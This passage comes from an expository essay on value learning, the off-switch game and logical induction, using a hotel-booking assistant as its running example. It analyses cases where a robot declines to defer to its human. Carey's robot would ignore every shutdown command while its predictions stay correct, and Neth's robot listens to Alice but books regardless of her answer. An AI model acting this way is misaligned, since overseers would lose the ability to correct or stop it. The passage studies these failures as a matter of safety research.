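Researchers have nevertheless made the lists much longer. Most past work on assistance games, a later name for CIRL, used only a few reward functions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a building game in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) replaces the fixed list with goals in ordinary language, which the agent can revise during a conversation. Alice could at least mention the station in that format.

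A longer list makes false certainty less likely, but the agent's forecast still depends on what the list contains. Every goal in the Minecraft game is something to build, so the list might have no hypothesis that fits a person who wants the assistant to leave a hillside alone. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes the same limit in a safety proof for an AI that only makes predictions. The guarantee is relative to the posterior, and the theorems do not show whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

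### Reserving probability for "none of these"

A designer could instead set aside some probability for the list being wrong. Suppose the booking robot gives 5% to "none of these" and splits the rest evenly between quiet and a low price. To predict Alice's answers under "none of these", the robot treats every share of "quiet" answers from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The table assumes that exactly 60% of Alice's answers are "quiet" at each stage.

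| Questions | Belief in quiet, two hypotheses | Belief in quiet, with 5% reserved | Belief in "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.999999 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | above 0.999999 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

At the start, the robot sees a 5% chance that it will end up sure only that its list is wrong, although its expected belief in "none of these" stays at 5%.

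The answers don't show what the room is worth to Alice if neither hypothesis is true, and whether the robot defers depends on what it assumes about this. If it thinks the room is then equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, Δ after fifty questions is about 1.9 instead of −2, and the robot lets her decide. If it assumes that the unknown case resembles the quiet one, Δ is −2 again. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) observes that unforeseen events can make it rational to refuse a bet on either side of a question. It also argues that their utilities need a separate rule, and proposes borrowing them from similar foreseen events. This seems risky for a value learner, because the case that looks most similar may be the hypothesis that misled it.

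### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

The robot can also test its list. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders. After each one, it estimated the human's values from that order alone and checked whether the estimate would have led it to choose the same action. A robot with the right features nearly always passes this check, so one that often failed it stayed obedient from then on. In the simulations, a robot that used the check did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and equally well when no features were missing.

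Carey described a robot that would pass a check of its predictions and still act badly. The robot cannot distinguish a particular good action from a bad one, so it treats them as the same action. It correctly predicts that the person will choose that action, but always performs the bad version. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every shutdown command, and all its predictions would still be correct.

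A flexible model of human error can also hide a missing value. A robot that estimated Alice's error rate along with her preference could conclude that she wants quiet and answers wrongly 40% of the time. Its forecasts would then be well calibrated, but it would still book the wrong room. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a method that makes a robot learn less from input that none of its hypotheses explains. The paper reports that the method can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise, and that it cannot tell whether the list of objectives or the model of the person is at fault. Dawid's theorem suggests that checking calibration on selected cases would be a sharper test. If the robot looked only at trips on which the quiet hotel was far from the station, it would probably find a pattern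 in Alice's "errors".

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the best hypothesis on the list with a catch-all predictor that only counts outcomes. If the list is right, there is at most a 5% chance that the catch-all will ever fit the record 20 times better. In Alice's case, the catch-all from the previous table fits the typical record of fifty answers 32 times better, which would warn the robot that its list of values may leave out the true one.

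Li and colleagues point out that a robot shouldn't always respond to an alarm by searching a richer set of hypotheses, because the search uses resources and is worthwhile only if enough decisions remain to benefit from it. In the hotel case, a robot with one booking left should probably just ask Alice about that booking. Li and colleagues also tested language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models' predictions shifted when the familiar rules failed, but with only the record to go on, the models didn't change their decision about whether to consider richer rules. Such a model would need a separate trigger to defer, since signs of misfit in its predictions may not affect what it does.

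### Values that nobody has thought of yet

A robot that knows its list is wrong still needs the missing hypothesis. Philosophers call coming to consider new possibilities "awareness growth". *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) explains the best-known rule for it, reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If someone mentions the station to the original robot after fifty questions, quiet stays a million times as probable as a low price. The rule does not determine how much probability the station should get.

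The old answers fit the station hypothesis 187 times better than the quiet one. If the robot gave the station hypothesis a probability of 1% and then counted those answers, the probability would rise to 65%. But anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits old data, such as "Alice was always going to give exactly these fifty answers". *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) showed that an earlier catch-all proposal loses the guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis. It offered a version that keeps a form of that guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for old data. Under that rule, the station hypothesis would start at 1% and need about 44 more typical answers to become as probable as the quiet one.

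An agent that expects to think of new possibilities can coherently expect to become less certain, as measured over the hypotheses it can name. The robot that gives 0.23 to quiet and 0.77 to "none of these" has an entropy of about 0.78 bits. If it thinks of four other things Alice might want and splits the 0.77 equally among them, its entropy rises to about 2.3 bits, while its belief in quiet stays at 0.23. The rule that expected entropy never rises applies only to a fixed list of hypotheses. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends a similar picture, in which a Bayesian with a catch-all keeps its old beliefs and learns to draw finer distinctions.

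The robot can't forecast which new possibility it will think of, but it may be able to forecast when it is likely to think of one. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) note in *Beyond Uncertainty* that awareness growth takes people by surprise, but that people seem to learn which situations tend to produce it. If six of a robot's last forty customers turned out to want something it had not considered, it would have grounds to assign a probability of about 15% to "none of these" when it starts with the next customer.

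It would also have a reason to consult Alice that a calculation over the current list leaves out. After fifty questions, the original robot expects to gain almost nothing from another answer of "quiet" or "low price". If it consulted people in proportion to expected information gain, as BoMAI does, it would by then have almost stopped talking to the one person who could tell it about the station. Its calculation also leaves out open questions such as "What else matters to you?", because none of the answers on its list would be new. Some robots now choose their questions better. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that vary widely between a person's demonstrations, explains in words what it is unsure about, and asks for a demonstration that covers the gap. A related method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) assumes that the robot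 already has a set of candidate features, so that robot could find out how much Alice cares about the walk only if someone had already included distance.

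## An agent that doubts its own updating or the person's answers

The robot that had never considered the station was wrong about Alice, but like almost every learner so far, it assumed that it would conditionalize on each answer. Conservation of expected evidence does not cover an agent that doubts that it will update this way. Such an agent has to forecast beliefs it does not endorse now, which changes its reasons for consulting people.

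### Treating a later self as an expert

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in 1984. Write P₀ for an agent's probabilities today and P₁ for its probabilities tomorrow. For any statement A and any number r, the principle requires that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Under the reflection principle, if the robot supposes that tomorrow it will be 90% sure Alice prefers quiet, then on that supposition it should be 90% sure today. Its belief today therefore equals the average of the beliefs it might hold tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. This equality is the martingale property, and it follows directly from the principle, which makes no reference to evidence or a rule for updating. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) describes the original principle as one about learning, or about favourable changes of belief in general.

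Van Fraassen defended the reflection principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but is sure to lose money on overall. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that it will be 90% sure tomorrow that Alice prefers quiet. It thinks that figure would be inflated, so if it assumes it will be 90% sure tomorrow, it gives only a 70% probability that she prefers quiet. Today it sells a bookmaker a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if she prefers quiet, with the sale void unless the robot is 90% sure tomorrow. It also makes an even bet that wins $10 if it is 90% sure tomorrow and loses $10 if not. If it is 90% sure tomorrow, it will buy the ticket back for $90, losing $20 on the ticket and winning $10 on the side bet, for a net loss of $10. If it is not, the ticket sale is void and it loses $10 on the side bet.

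David Lewis had devised a similar argument for conditionalization. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), he proved that a bookmaker can exploit an agent that uses any other update rule in certain natural learning situations. The paper also notes that arguments from bets made at different times are especially controversial, partly because they seem to prove too much.

Van Fraassen later stopped relying on bets. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) describes a weather forecaster who, at six in the evening, announces a 50% chance of rain and, at eight the next morning, revises the figure by following a manual. Someone studies the manual and finds that every possible set of overnight data would bring the figure below 20%. The evening forecast is then no longer a good estimate of the morning one, and van Fraassen thinks a forecaster with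 professional integrity could not be content with this. He proposes a weaker rule, that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold. The rule also applies to people whose probabilities are vague.

### The drug, the dinner and the magician

Some foreseeable changes of belief do not come from learning. In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, Christensen (1991) criticized both the reflection principle and the betting argument for it. His best-known counterexample is a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If someone knows she will take LSQ tomorrow and knows its effect, the reflection principle requires her to be 99% sure today that she will be able to fly tomorrow.

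*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample. In William Talbott's, a man eating spaghetti expects that he will later forget this dinner and remember only that he has spaghetti at about one dinner in ten. He should not lower his present confidence that he is eating spaghetti to 10%. A robot whose engineers plan to delete last month's conversations is in a similar position. In Patrick Maher's, a magician will report the result of a fair coin toss. He is 90% likely to know the result and will otherwise guess, but he is so eloquent that his listener will believe him completely. Briggs adds the case of an agnostic who may enrol at a university where the professors' views on belief would probably turn her into a theist. Her expectation of being converted there isn't evidence that God exists.

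Christensen and Briggs agree that the person who expects to take LSQ need not believe that she can fly, but for different reasons. Christensen argued that a person's beliefs at different times need not cohere, any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs found this too permissive, since an agent that plans and draws inferences needs its earlier and later beliefs to cohere more than two strangers' beliefs do.

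Briggs instead keeps conditionalization as a requirement and limits reflection to agents that trust their later updating. The agent must be certain that it will conditionalize and that whatever it takes as evidence will be true. If it also knows its own present probabilities, and its possible total bodies of evidence are mutually exclusive and cover every case, reflection follows from the probability axioms. One of the six supposed counterexamples then fails, because a scientist who expects to receive sound evidence against her hypothesis, and to respond to it correctly, should already doubt the hypothesis.

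On this account, the Dutch book reveals what Briggs calls self-doubt rather than incoherence. The robot loses its $10 only because tomorrow it will make the last trade based on a belief it distrusts today. Its present beliefs can all be true together, and it is not at fault for expecting a lapse if it has good grounds to expect one.

### What is left of the martingale property

An agent that distrusts its later beliefs can still use them by correcting for the expected error. Briggs writes this as

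P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D(r)

where D(r) is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed what its evidence will support. The magician's listener will be certain of heads after a report of heads. Since the report has a 95% chance of being right (90% from knowledge and 5% from a lucky guess), D is 0.05 and today's conditional belief should be 0.95. Averaging Briggs's equation over all values of r gives

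belief now = expected later belief − expected distortion

The agent's expected later belief therefore equals its current belief (the martingale property) only if the distortions average zero. An agent that is certain it will conditionalize on true evidence meets this condition. So does an agent that expects its overrating and underrating of evidence to cancel exactly, though Briggs regards such cancellation as a coincidence.

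Suppose Alice's assistant is 80% sure that she prefers quiet, and it discovers a fault that will make it count her next answer twice. As before, her answers are right 80% of the time.

| | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Average belief | Average variance by its later belief | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the answer once | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
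| Counts the answer twice | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.062 | 0.148 |

The assistant can coherently expect its belief to fall from 0.80 to 0.73, and it has no reason to lower it now, because the fall will come entirely from the fault. The last two columns show that an assistant with the fault expects to feel more certain than one without it, even though its belief will on average be further from the truth. Asking would barely reduce its expected squared error below the current 0.16. An overseer who asked how uncertain it expected to be tomorrow would find the answer encouraging, but the extra certainty would come from the fault.

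A small doubt moves the agent's expected future belief only slightly away from its present one. If the assistant gives the fault a probability of 10%, it expects its belief to average 0.793, compared with 0.8 now. Briggs likewise argues that an agent that is nearly certain that it will conditionalize should nearly obey reflection.

### Refusing free information

Good's theorem says that a free observation never lowers an agent's expected utility, but it has the same restriction. *Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth, 2023) showed that an agent unsure of its own updating can be rationally required to turn down information that is free, true and relevant.

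In one of his examples, a gambler can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin. Because she doesn't know the coin's bias, a head on the first toss would raise her probability of a head on the second to two thirds, and the same holds for tails. She can choose a bet now or after seeing the first toss. The table gives the value of each bet that the second toss will match the first.

| Bet | Expected value if she is 2/3 sure | Expected value if she is 95% sure |
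|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0 | 0 |
| Win $1 or lose $1 | $0.33 | $0.90 |
| Win $2 or lose $10 | −$2.00 | $1.40 |

Before either toss, no bet is worth more than zero. If she looks at the first toss and conditionalizes, she will take the small bet and expect to gain a third of a dollar. But she gives some probability, ε, to overreacting and becoming 95% sure. She would then take the large bet, which by her present reckoning is worth −$2. Looking is therefore worth

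(1 − ε) / 3 − 2ε

This is negative when ε is above one seventh, and she should then refuse to look. She should refuse even if she is in fact a perfect conditionalizer, because the refusal depends only on her doubt. In Neth's version she becomes 90% sure, but the two bets would then tie at 80 cents, so this example uses a slightly larger overreaction.

Neth also proved more generally that if the agent's failures are unrelated to which action is best, then any probability of not conditionalizing, however small, makes free information harmful in expectation for some set of choices. On the same assumption, doubt about updating can never make information more valuable. The first result guarantees only that such a set of choices exists. Whether free information is harmful in a robot's actual choice about a hotel depends on how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do.

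Neth applied this argument to the off-switch game in 2025. The game's main theorem relies on the value of learning, so a robot that does not expect to gain by learning may have no incentive to ask. He gives several reasons why a built system would doubt its own updating. It is a physical object whose machinery can fail in many ways, and a sufficiently advanced system would realize this. If it gave such failures a probability of zero and went on conditionalizing, no evidence could ever raise that probability.

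His other reason is computational. Cooper proved in 1990 that conditionalization is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, a standard way of representing probabilities over many connected facts. This means that no known method solves every case quickly as the networks grow. Even approximating the right answer is NP-hard. With continuous quantities, no program can conditionalize correctly in every case. These results concern the hardest cases, so they do not prevent an assistant with two hypotheses about Alice from updating exactly. They matter more for a system that tries to represent everything people might value.

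### A robot that fears being misled

A robot that is certain of its updating could also decline free evidence if it does not maximize expected utility. Neth's example is Lara Buchak's theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a choice. Such an agent gives more weight to the possibility that the evidence will be misleading.

In one version of Buchak's rule, an agent starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that Alice would like a hotel, which is worth 10 to her if she does and −10 if she doesn't. Booking now is worth −10 + 20 × 0.9² = 6.2 by this rule. The robot could first read reviews that are right 80% of the time. After bad reviews it would be 69% sure, booking would be worth slightly less than nothing, and it would not book. Reading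 the reviews therefore gives a 72% chance of 10, a 26% chance of 0 and a 2% chance of −10. By the same rule this is worth

−10 + 10 × 0.98² + 10 × 0.72² = 4.8

The robot does better by its own standard if it books without reading the reviews. It can foresee that bad reviews would stop it from booking, and most bad reviews (18 of every 26) would be about a hotel Alice would have liked.

Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against the rule or in favour of avoiding evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) that if Buchak's kind of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable on purely epistemic grounds. A designer who prefers a robot that always welcomes evidence could have it maximise expected utility instead. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and might want their machines to be too, so giving up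 that sensitivity would be a real drawback.

### An answer that is sure to leave the agent less certain

Neth's remaining case is an agent with imprecise probabilities. It has a set of priors because its evidence is too limited to single one out, and it conditionalizes each one separately. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) examines the value of information for such agents.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether Alice prefers the north or the south side of a hotel, and its priors for north cover every probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The hotel assigns the side by tossing a fair coin, heads for north and tails for south. Before the toss, every prior gives exactly a one-half chance that the room will suit Alice, because the coin matches her preference half the time whatever that preference is.

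The coin lands heads, so the room suits Alice only if she prefers north, and the probability that it suits her ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If the coin had landed tails, the room would suit her only if she prefers south, and the range would be the same. The robot therefore knows before the toss that seeing the result will replace a precise probability of 0.5 with this range, an effect statisticians call dilation.

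Each prior in the set still obeys conservation of expected evidence. The prior that gives north 0.1, for example, moves to 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails, which average 0.5. The set widens after either result because its members move in opposite directions. This is the polarization of two people over a coin toss, described earlier, but within one agent. Dilation satisfies van Fraassen's weaker rule, since 50% lies within the range. But an agent whose range dilates can't forecast that it will on average become no less certain, as an agent with a single prior always can.

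The robot's response to this depends on how it chooses with a set of priors. One cautious rule is to rank each option by its expected value under the least favourable prior. Suppose the room is worth 10 to Alice if it suits her and −5 if it doesn't, and that asking her reduces the value by 2 but tells the robot whether the room suits her.

| | Before the toss | After either result, under the least favourable prior |
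|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| Ask Alice | 3 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The robot would ask Alice before the toss but do nothing after it, because under the least favourable prior the room then has only a 10% chance of suiting her, and asking isn't worth the trouble. It could foresee this and would rather not learn which side the hotel has assigned. The result of the toss makes the robot less certain about whether the room suits Alice, yet gives it less reason to ask her. If asking took no trouble, the robot would still ask under every prior, so it stops deferring because of the combination of dilation, the trouble of asking and the cautious rule.

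### Answers that mislead

In Neth's second argument, the robot can maximize expected utility, trust its updating and hold a single prior. It doubts only whether Alice's answer will reflect what she wants. The communication line may turn her "no" into a "yes", or she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically.

His example is the more promising of the two hotels, with a utility anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and deferring to an Alice who is always right is worth 40.5. Now suppose that with probability ε she gives the wrong answer, whichever answer would have been right. The hotel has a 90% chance of being good for her, and is then worth 45 on average. Otherwise it is worth −5. Deferring is therefore worth

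0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking outright is better as soon as ε is above 0.5 / 41, or about 1.2%. The same calculation for the first hotel, with a utility from −40 to 60, gives 18 − 26ε, compared with 10 for booking. There the robot should defer unless Alice errs more than 31% of the time. In general, for a robot that would otherwise book, the highest error rate at which it should still defer is

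expected loss avoided ÷ (expected loss avoided + expected gain kept)

where both quantities assume that she is always right. For any error rate above zero, a robot can be confident enough to skip the question. The limiting case is the robot with no uncertainty at all, which never does best by deferring to a fallible person, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds.

A robot can also forecast how its tolerance for a person's mistakes will change. Suppose it can read reviews that reveal whether the second hotel is worth more than 20. If they show that it is (a 70% chance), the robot would tolerate no errors from Alice. Otherwise, it would defer to her if she errs up to 20% of the time. If she errs 2% of the time, the robot would book without asking her today, but there is a 30% chance that it would ask her after reading the reviews.

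### Listening without obeying

Good's theorem still holds in this example, but it applies only to listening to Alice. A robot that defers to her also gives up the option of booking after she says "no", and Neth shows that this loss matters if she can be wrong.

With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68. If the robot listens and she says "no", it still sees a 16% chance that the hotel is good for her, and the possible gain is large enough that booking is worth 2.8 on average. The robot therefore books whatever she says. Listening is worth exactly 40, the same as not asking, so the robot is willing to listen but will ignore her answer. Neth calls the remaining incentive "cold comfort".

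Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot should treat people who give mistaken orders this way, and Neth accepts that the robot acts rationally given its own beliefs. He objects that its confidence comes from its prior, and the right prior may be as hard to write down as the right reward function, which designers had turned to value uncertainty to avoid specifying. If Alice never errs, the robot defers under any prior that leaves it unsure whether the action is good for her, but once she may err, whether it defers depends on the prior.

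The two hotels show how much this can matter. Suppose Alice errs 2% of the time and the hotel's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. A robot with that prior defers to her, and she gets 17.5 on average. A robot that wrongly places the utility between −10 and 90 books without asking, and she gets 10 on average. If Alice were infallible, both robots would ask, and the wrong prior would not reduce her utility.

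The reply therefore seems right for a robot whose prior deserves trust, but weak as a defence of the original guarantee. Neth argues that misleading answers are common enough to make a robot's refusal to defer a real possibility, though he doesn't claim that robots would usually refuse and doesn't estimate how often they would. He also argues that a single refusal could be disastrous if the action is irreversible, and borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

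The robot would defer again if it were made to ignore the possibility of misleading answers. But Neth thinks a system this naive about people would perform badly at many tasks, such as the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, and so probably wouldn't be seriously used. He sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an AI system will be beneficial, because strong proofs need assumptions that may never hold for a real agent, and little can be proved from the weaker assumptions that realistic agents satisfy.

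### When self-doubt is a reason to ask

Neth notes that his two arguments apply to different versions of the game. If Alice's answer takes effect automatically, the robot never has to interpret it, so only her mistakes matter. If the robot hears the answer and then decides for itself, it can correct for her mistakes, but its own faulty updating can lead it to a bad decision. Self-doubt can therefore make the robot either more or less willing to ask Alice, depending on the version.

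In the first hotel case, suppose again that asking Alice costs 2 and reading the reviews is free. The robot now thinks there is some chance that it will conclude the opposite of what the reviews or Alice's answer indicate. Alice makes no mistakes.

| Chance of the opposite conclusion | Book now | Read the reviews, then choose alone | Ask, and let her answer take effect | Ask, then act on its own interpretation |
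|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 17.5 | 16 | 16 |
| 5% | 10 | 16.3 | 16 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 16 | 13.4 |
| 40% | 10 | 7.5 | 16 | 5.6 |

A robot that doesn't doubt itself reads the reviews without involving Alice. If it puts its chance of error above 6%, it prefers to let her decide, because her judgement doesn't depend on the robot's own updating. Asking her is never its best option if it has to interpret her answer itself. Above a 30% chance of error, a robot that cannot hand over the decision would book without reading the reviews or asking her.

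Alice's own reliability matters too. If she errs with probability ε and the robot with probability q, handing her the decision is better than reading the reviews when

25q > 1.5 + 26ε

If she errs 5% of the time, the robot's own error rate would have to be above 11%. The formula treats her mistakes as independent of the robot's. If she bases her decision on a summary the robot wrote, she may repeat its error, and her check may add very little.

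The robot also has to hand over the decision while it still doubts itself, because it can't rely on its later self to seek the check. A robot that has misread the reviews will trust its conclusion, just as someone who has taken LSQ will believe that she can fly. If it takes good reviews for bad ones, it will expect to gain only 1 and lose 2 by asking, so it won't ask. Ulysses, to whom van Fraassen's title refers, acted in advance by ordering his crew to tie him to the mast before the ship reached the Sirens. He also stopped their ears with wax so that the song could not mislead them.

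## A reasoner that grows more certain by thinking: logical induction

An agent can also change its beliefs by thinking, without any new experience. Suppose Alice is planning a tour of fifteen cities and tells her assistant that she wants the shortest total travelling time. The assistant has every timetable, so it has all the facts it needs to work out whether the best tour starts in the north or the south, and therefore which hotel she wants for the first night. But there are more than a trillion orders in which to visit fifteen cities, and the assistant has not compared them.

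Some deeper questions about values may be like this. If what Alice would endorse after long reflection follows from facts about her that the assistant already has, the question has an answer, even though nobody has worked it out.

Logical uncertainty is doubt about what follows from known facts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with the example of someone who knows a computer's program but is unsure of its output. She may be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see, and thinking can't tell her how the coin landed. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, in which case she is unsure only because she hasn't done the calculation and could find the answer by thinking alone.

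Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digits of π. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A coherent learner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. I. J. Good, who later proved the theorem on free information, had recognized the problem by 1950.

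A learner that conditionalizes perfectly has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows, so its expected information gain from a night of thinking is zero. Alice's assistant can expect to learn a good deal by thinking overnight, so it needs a different theory to predict how much it will learn and to judge whether to trust the result.

Neth argued that a robot has reason to doubt itself because exact updating is difficult. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) answers a similar objection by arguing that approximate updating is still better than having no uncertainty at all. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what an agent should expect of its own later approximations.

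### Trusting one's own proofs

A cautious designer might let the assistant act only on what it can prove, and let it rely on any proof it finds later. The assistant would then have to affirm, for every sentence φ,

if I prove φ, then φ is true

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why this fails. Let φ be "0 = 1". The assistant can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so if it affirms the rule for this sentence, it is in effect affirming "I will never prove that 0 = 1", which is a statement of its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system strong enough to reason about arithmetic and its own proofs can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case it can prove anything.

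Limiting the general rule to harmless sentences, such as "the shortest tour starts in the north", doesn't work either. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can already prove.

The theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose a system proves the rule for φ, and we add "φ is false" to it as an assumption. The enlarged system then proves that the original one never proves φ. The original system fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged one is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means the original system proves φ.

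The assistant therefore can't use a proof tonight to justify believing whatever it proves tomorrow about the tour. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that the logician Raymond Smullyan called such agents "modest" because they trust the particular beliefs they have proved but not their beliefs in general. The paper looks for logics that avoid the obstacle by weakening one of the conditions behind it. One candidate for weakening is the rule that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it.

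### A market in unproven sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues designed a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that sets a daily price for every sentence in a formal language, whether or not the sentence has been proven. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents represents a probability of 60%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

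A trader is a program that sees all the prices up to and including today's and places orders to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value its holdings, one considers every assignment of truth and falsehood that the list of proven sentences does not yet rule out. The trader exploits the market if these valuations have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed loss. The logical induction criterion is that

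no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

In one of the paper's examples, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproven claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the prover has proved the first sentence and disproved the second, these holdings are worth $3 if the conjecture is true and $4 if it is false. The trader gains at least 53 cents without knowing whether the conjecture is true. If it could make such a trade every day, it would exploit the market.

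The logical induction criterion weakens the Dutch book standard for rational belief. Under the usual standard, every limited reasoner counts as irrational, because a bookmaker who has finished the tour calculation can take money from an assistant that hasn't. A logical inductor only has to withstand betting strategies that an efficient program could carry out, and only in the long run.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover of this kind. Their algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders, limits each one's losses, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain at most a tiny amount. The proof requires traders to change their orders continuously as prices change, so a trader that would buy at one price and sell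 at another must do neither at some price in between.

Prices can become accurate long before the proofs arrive. If a quick program can list theorems, one for each day, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long the prover will take to reach it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven claims after verifying enough of them. If no efficient pattern predicts which sentences are true, the price tends to the fraction that are true. Suppose the assistant plans a new tour each day, 60% of the best tours start in the north, and no efficient method predicts which ones. It will learn to give "the best tour starts in the north" a probability of about 0.6 before calculating that day's tour.

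### A price change that a trader can foresee

Suppose that the assistant's price for "today's tour starts in the north" is always 60 cents on the first day and 70 cents on the next. A trader can buy one share each day and sell it the day after. It makes 10 cents per tour, or $100 after a thousand tours, wherever the tours start, and it never risks more than 60 cents. A logical inductor cannot keep changing its prices this way forever.

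The trader must follow the continuity rule, so it might buy a whole share at 60 cents or less, none at 65 cents or more, and a fraction in between. The rule makes no difference here because the price on the first day is always 60 cents.

A trader can also profit when nobody knows which way the price will move. The market sets prices for sentences about its own future prices, so the trader can build a contract that pays whatever the share will cost tomorrow. Suppose this contract costs 70 cents today and the share costs 60. The trader sells the contract and buys the share. If tomorrow's price is q, the trader sells the share for q and owes q on the contract, leaving a profit of 10 cents whatever q is. The inductor can therefore avoid exploitation only if its present price comes to match its present expectation of its later price.

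### What the inductor expects of its later self

Four theorems in *Logical Induction* describe what an inductor believes on day n about its beliefs on a later day m. The first concerns a quantity X between 0 and 1 that a formula determines, such as the output of a program. Pₙ and Eₙ are the probabilities and expected values the inductor assigns on day n, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.

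| Theorem | Statement |
|---|---|
| Expected future expectations | Eₙ[X] ≈ Eₙ[Eₘ[X]] |
| No expected net update | Pₙ(φ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φ)] |
| No expected net update under conditionals | Eₙ[X × w] ≈ Eₙ[Eₘ[X] × w] |
| Self-trust | Eₙ[1(φ) × s] ≳ p × Eₙ[s] |

Each theorem applies to a sequence of questions, one per day, that an efficient program can write out. The sign ≈ means the gap between the two sides tends to zero as n grows, and ≳ means any amount by which the left side falls below the right tends to zero.

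The theorem on expected future expectations implies that a logical inductor won't keep valuing quantities at 0.6 while expecting to value them at 0.7 later. The theorem of no expected net update is the special case in which the quantity is 1(φ), which equals 1 if the sentence φ is true and 0 otherwise. This is the martingale property applied to beliefs that change through thinking, and it holds even though the inductor does not conditionalize on a complete prior.

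The conditional version adds a weight w between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the later prices. Someone can choose w to pick out the occasions on which the inductor will value X above 0.7, for example. On those occasions, its present estimate of X must match the estimate it expects to have later. The self-trust theorem applies the same idea to probabilities. The quantity s is a softened version of "the later probability of φ is above p", so the theorem comes to roughly this:

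Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) is at least about p

Even if the inductor now thinks φ is unlikely, when it supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ, it gives φ a probability of at least about 95% under that supposition. Garrabrant and colleagues derive this approximate form of the reflection principle from the trading criterion instead of imposing it as a separate requirement.

The conditional theorem also determines what the inductor can expect about its later uncertainty, by a short derivation. Let X be 1(φ) and let the weight w be the later probability itself. The theorem then gives

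Eₙ[1(φ) × Pₘ(φ)] ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φ)²]

Because the inductor expects no net update, the expected squared error of its later belief and the expected variance of that belief are both approximately Pₙ(φ) − Eₙ[Pₘ(φ)²]. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so this quantity is at most about Pₙ(φ) × (1 − Pₙ(φ)), which is today's variance. An inductor can therefore expect thinking to make it both more certain and correspondingly more accurate.

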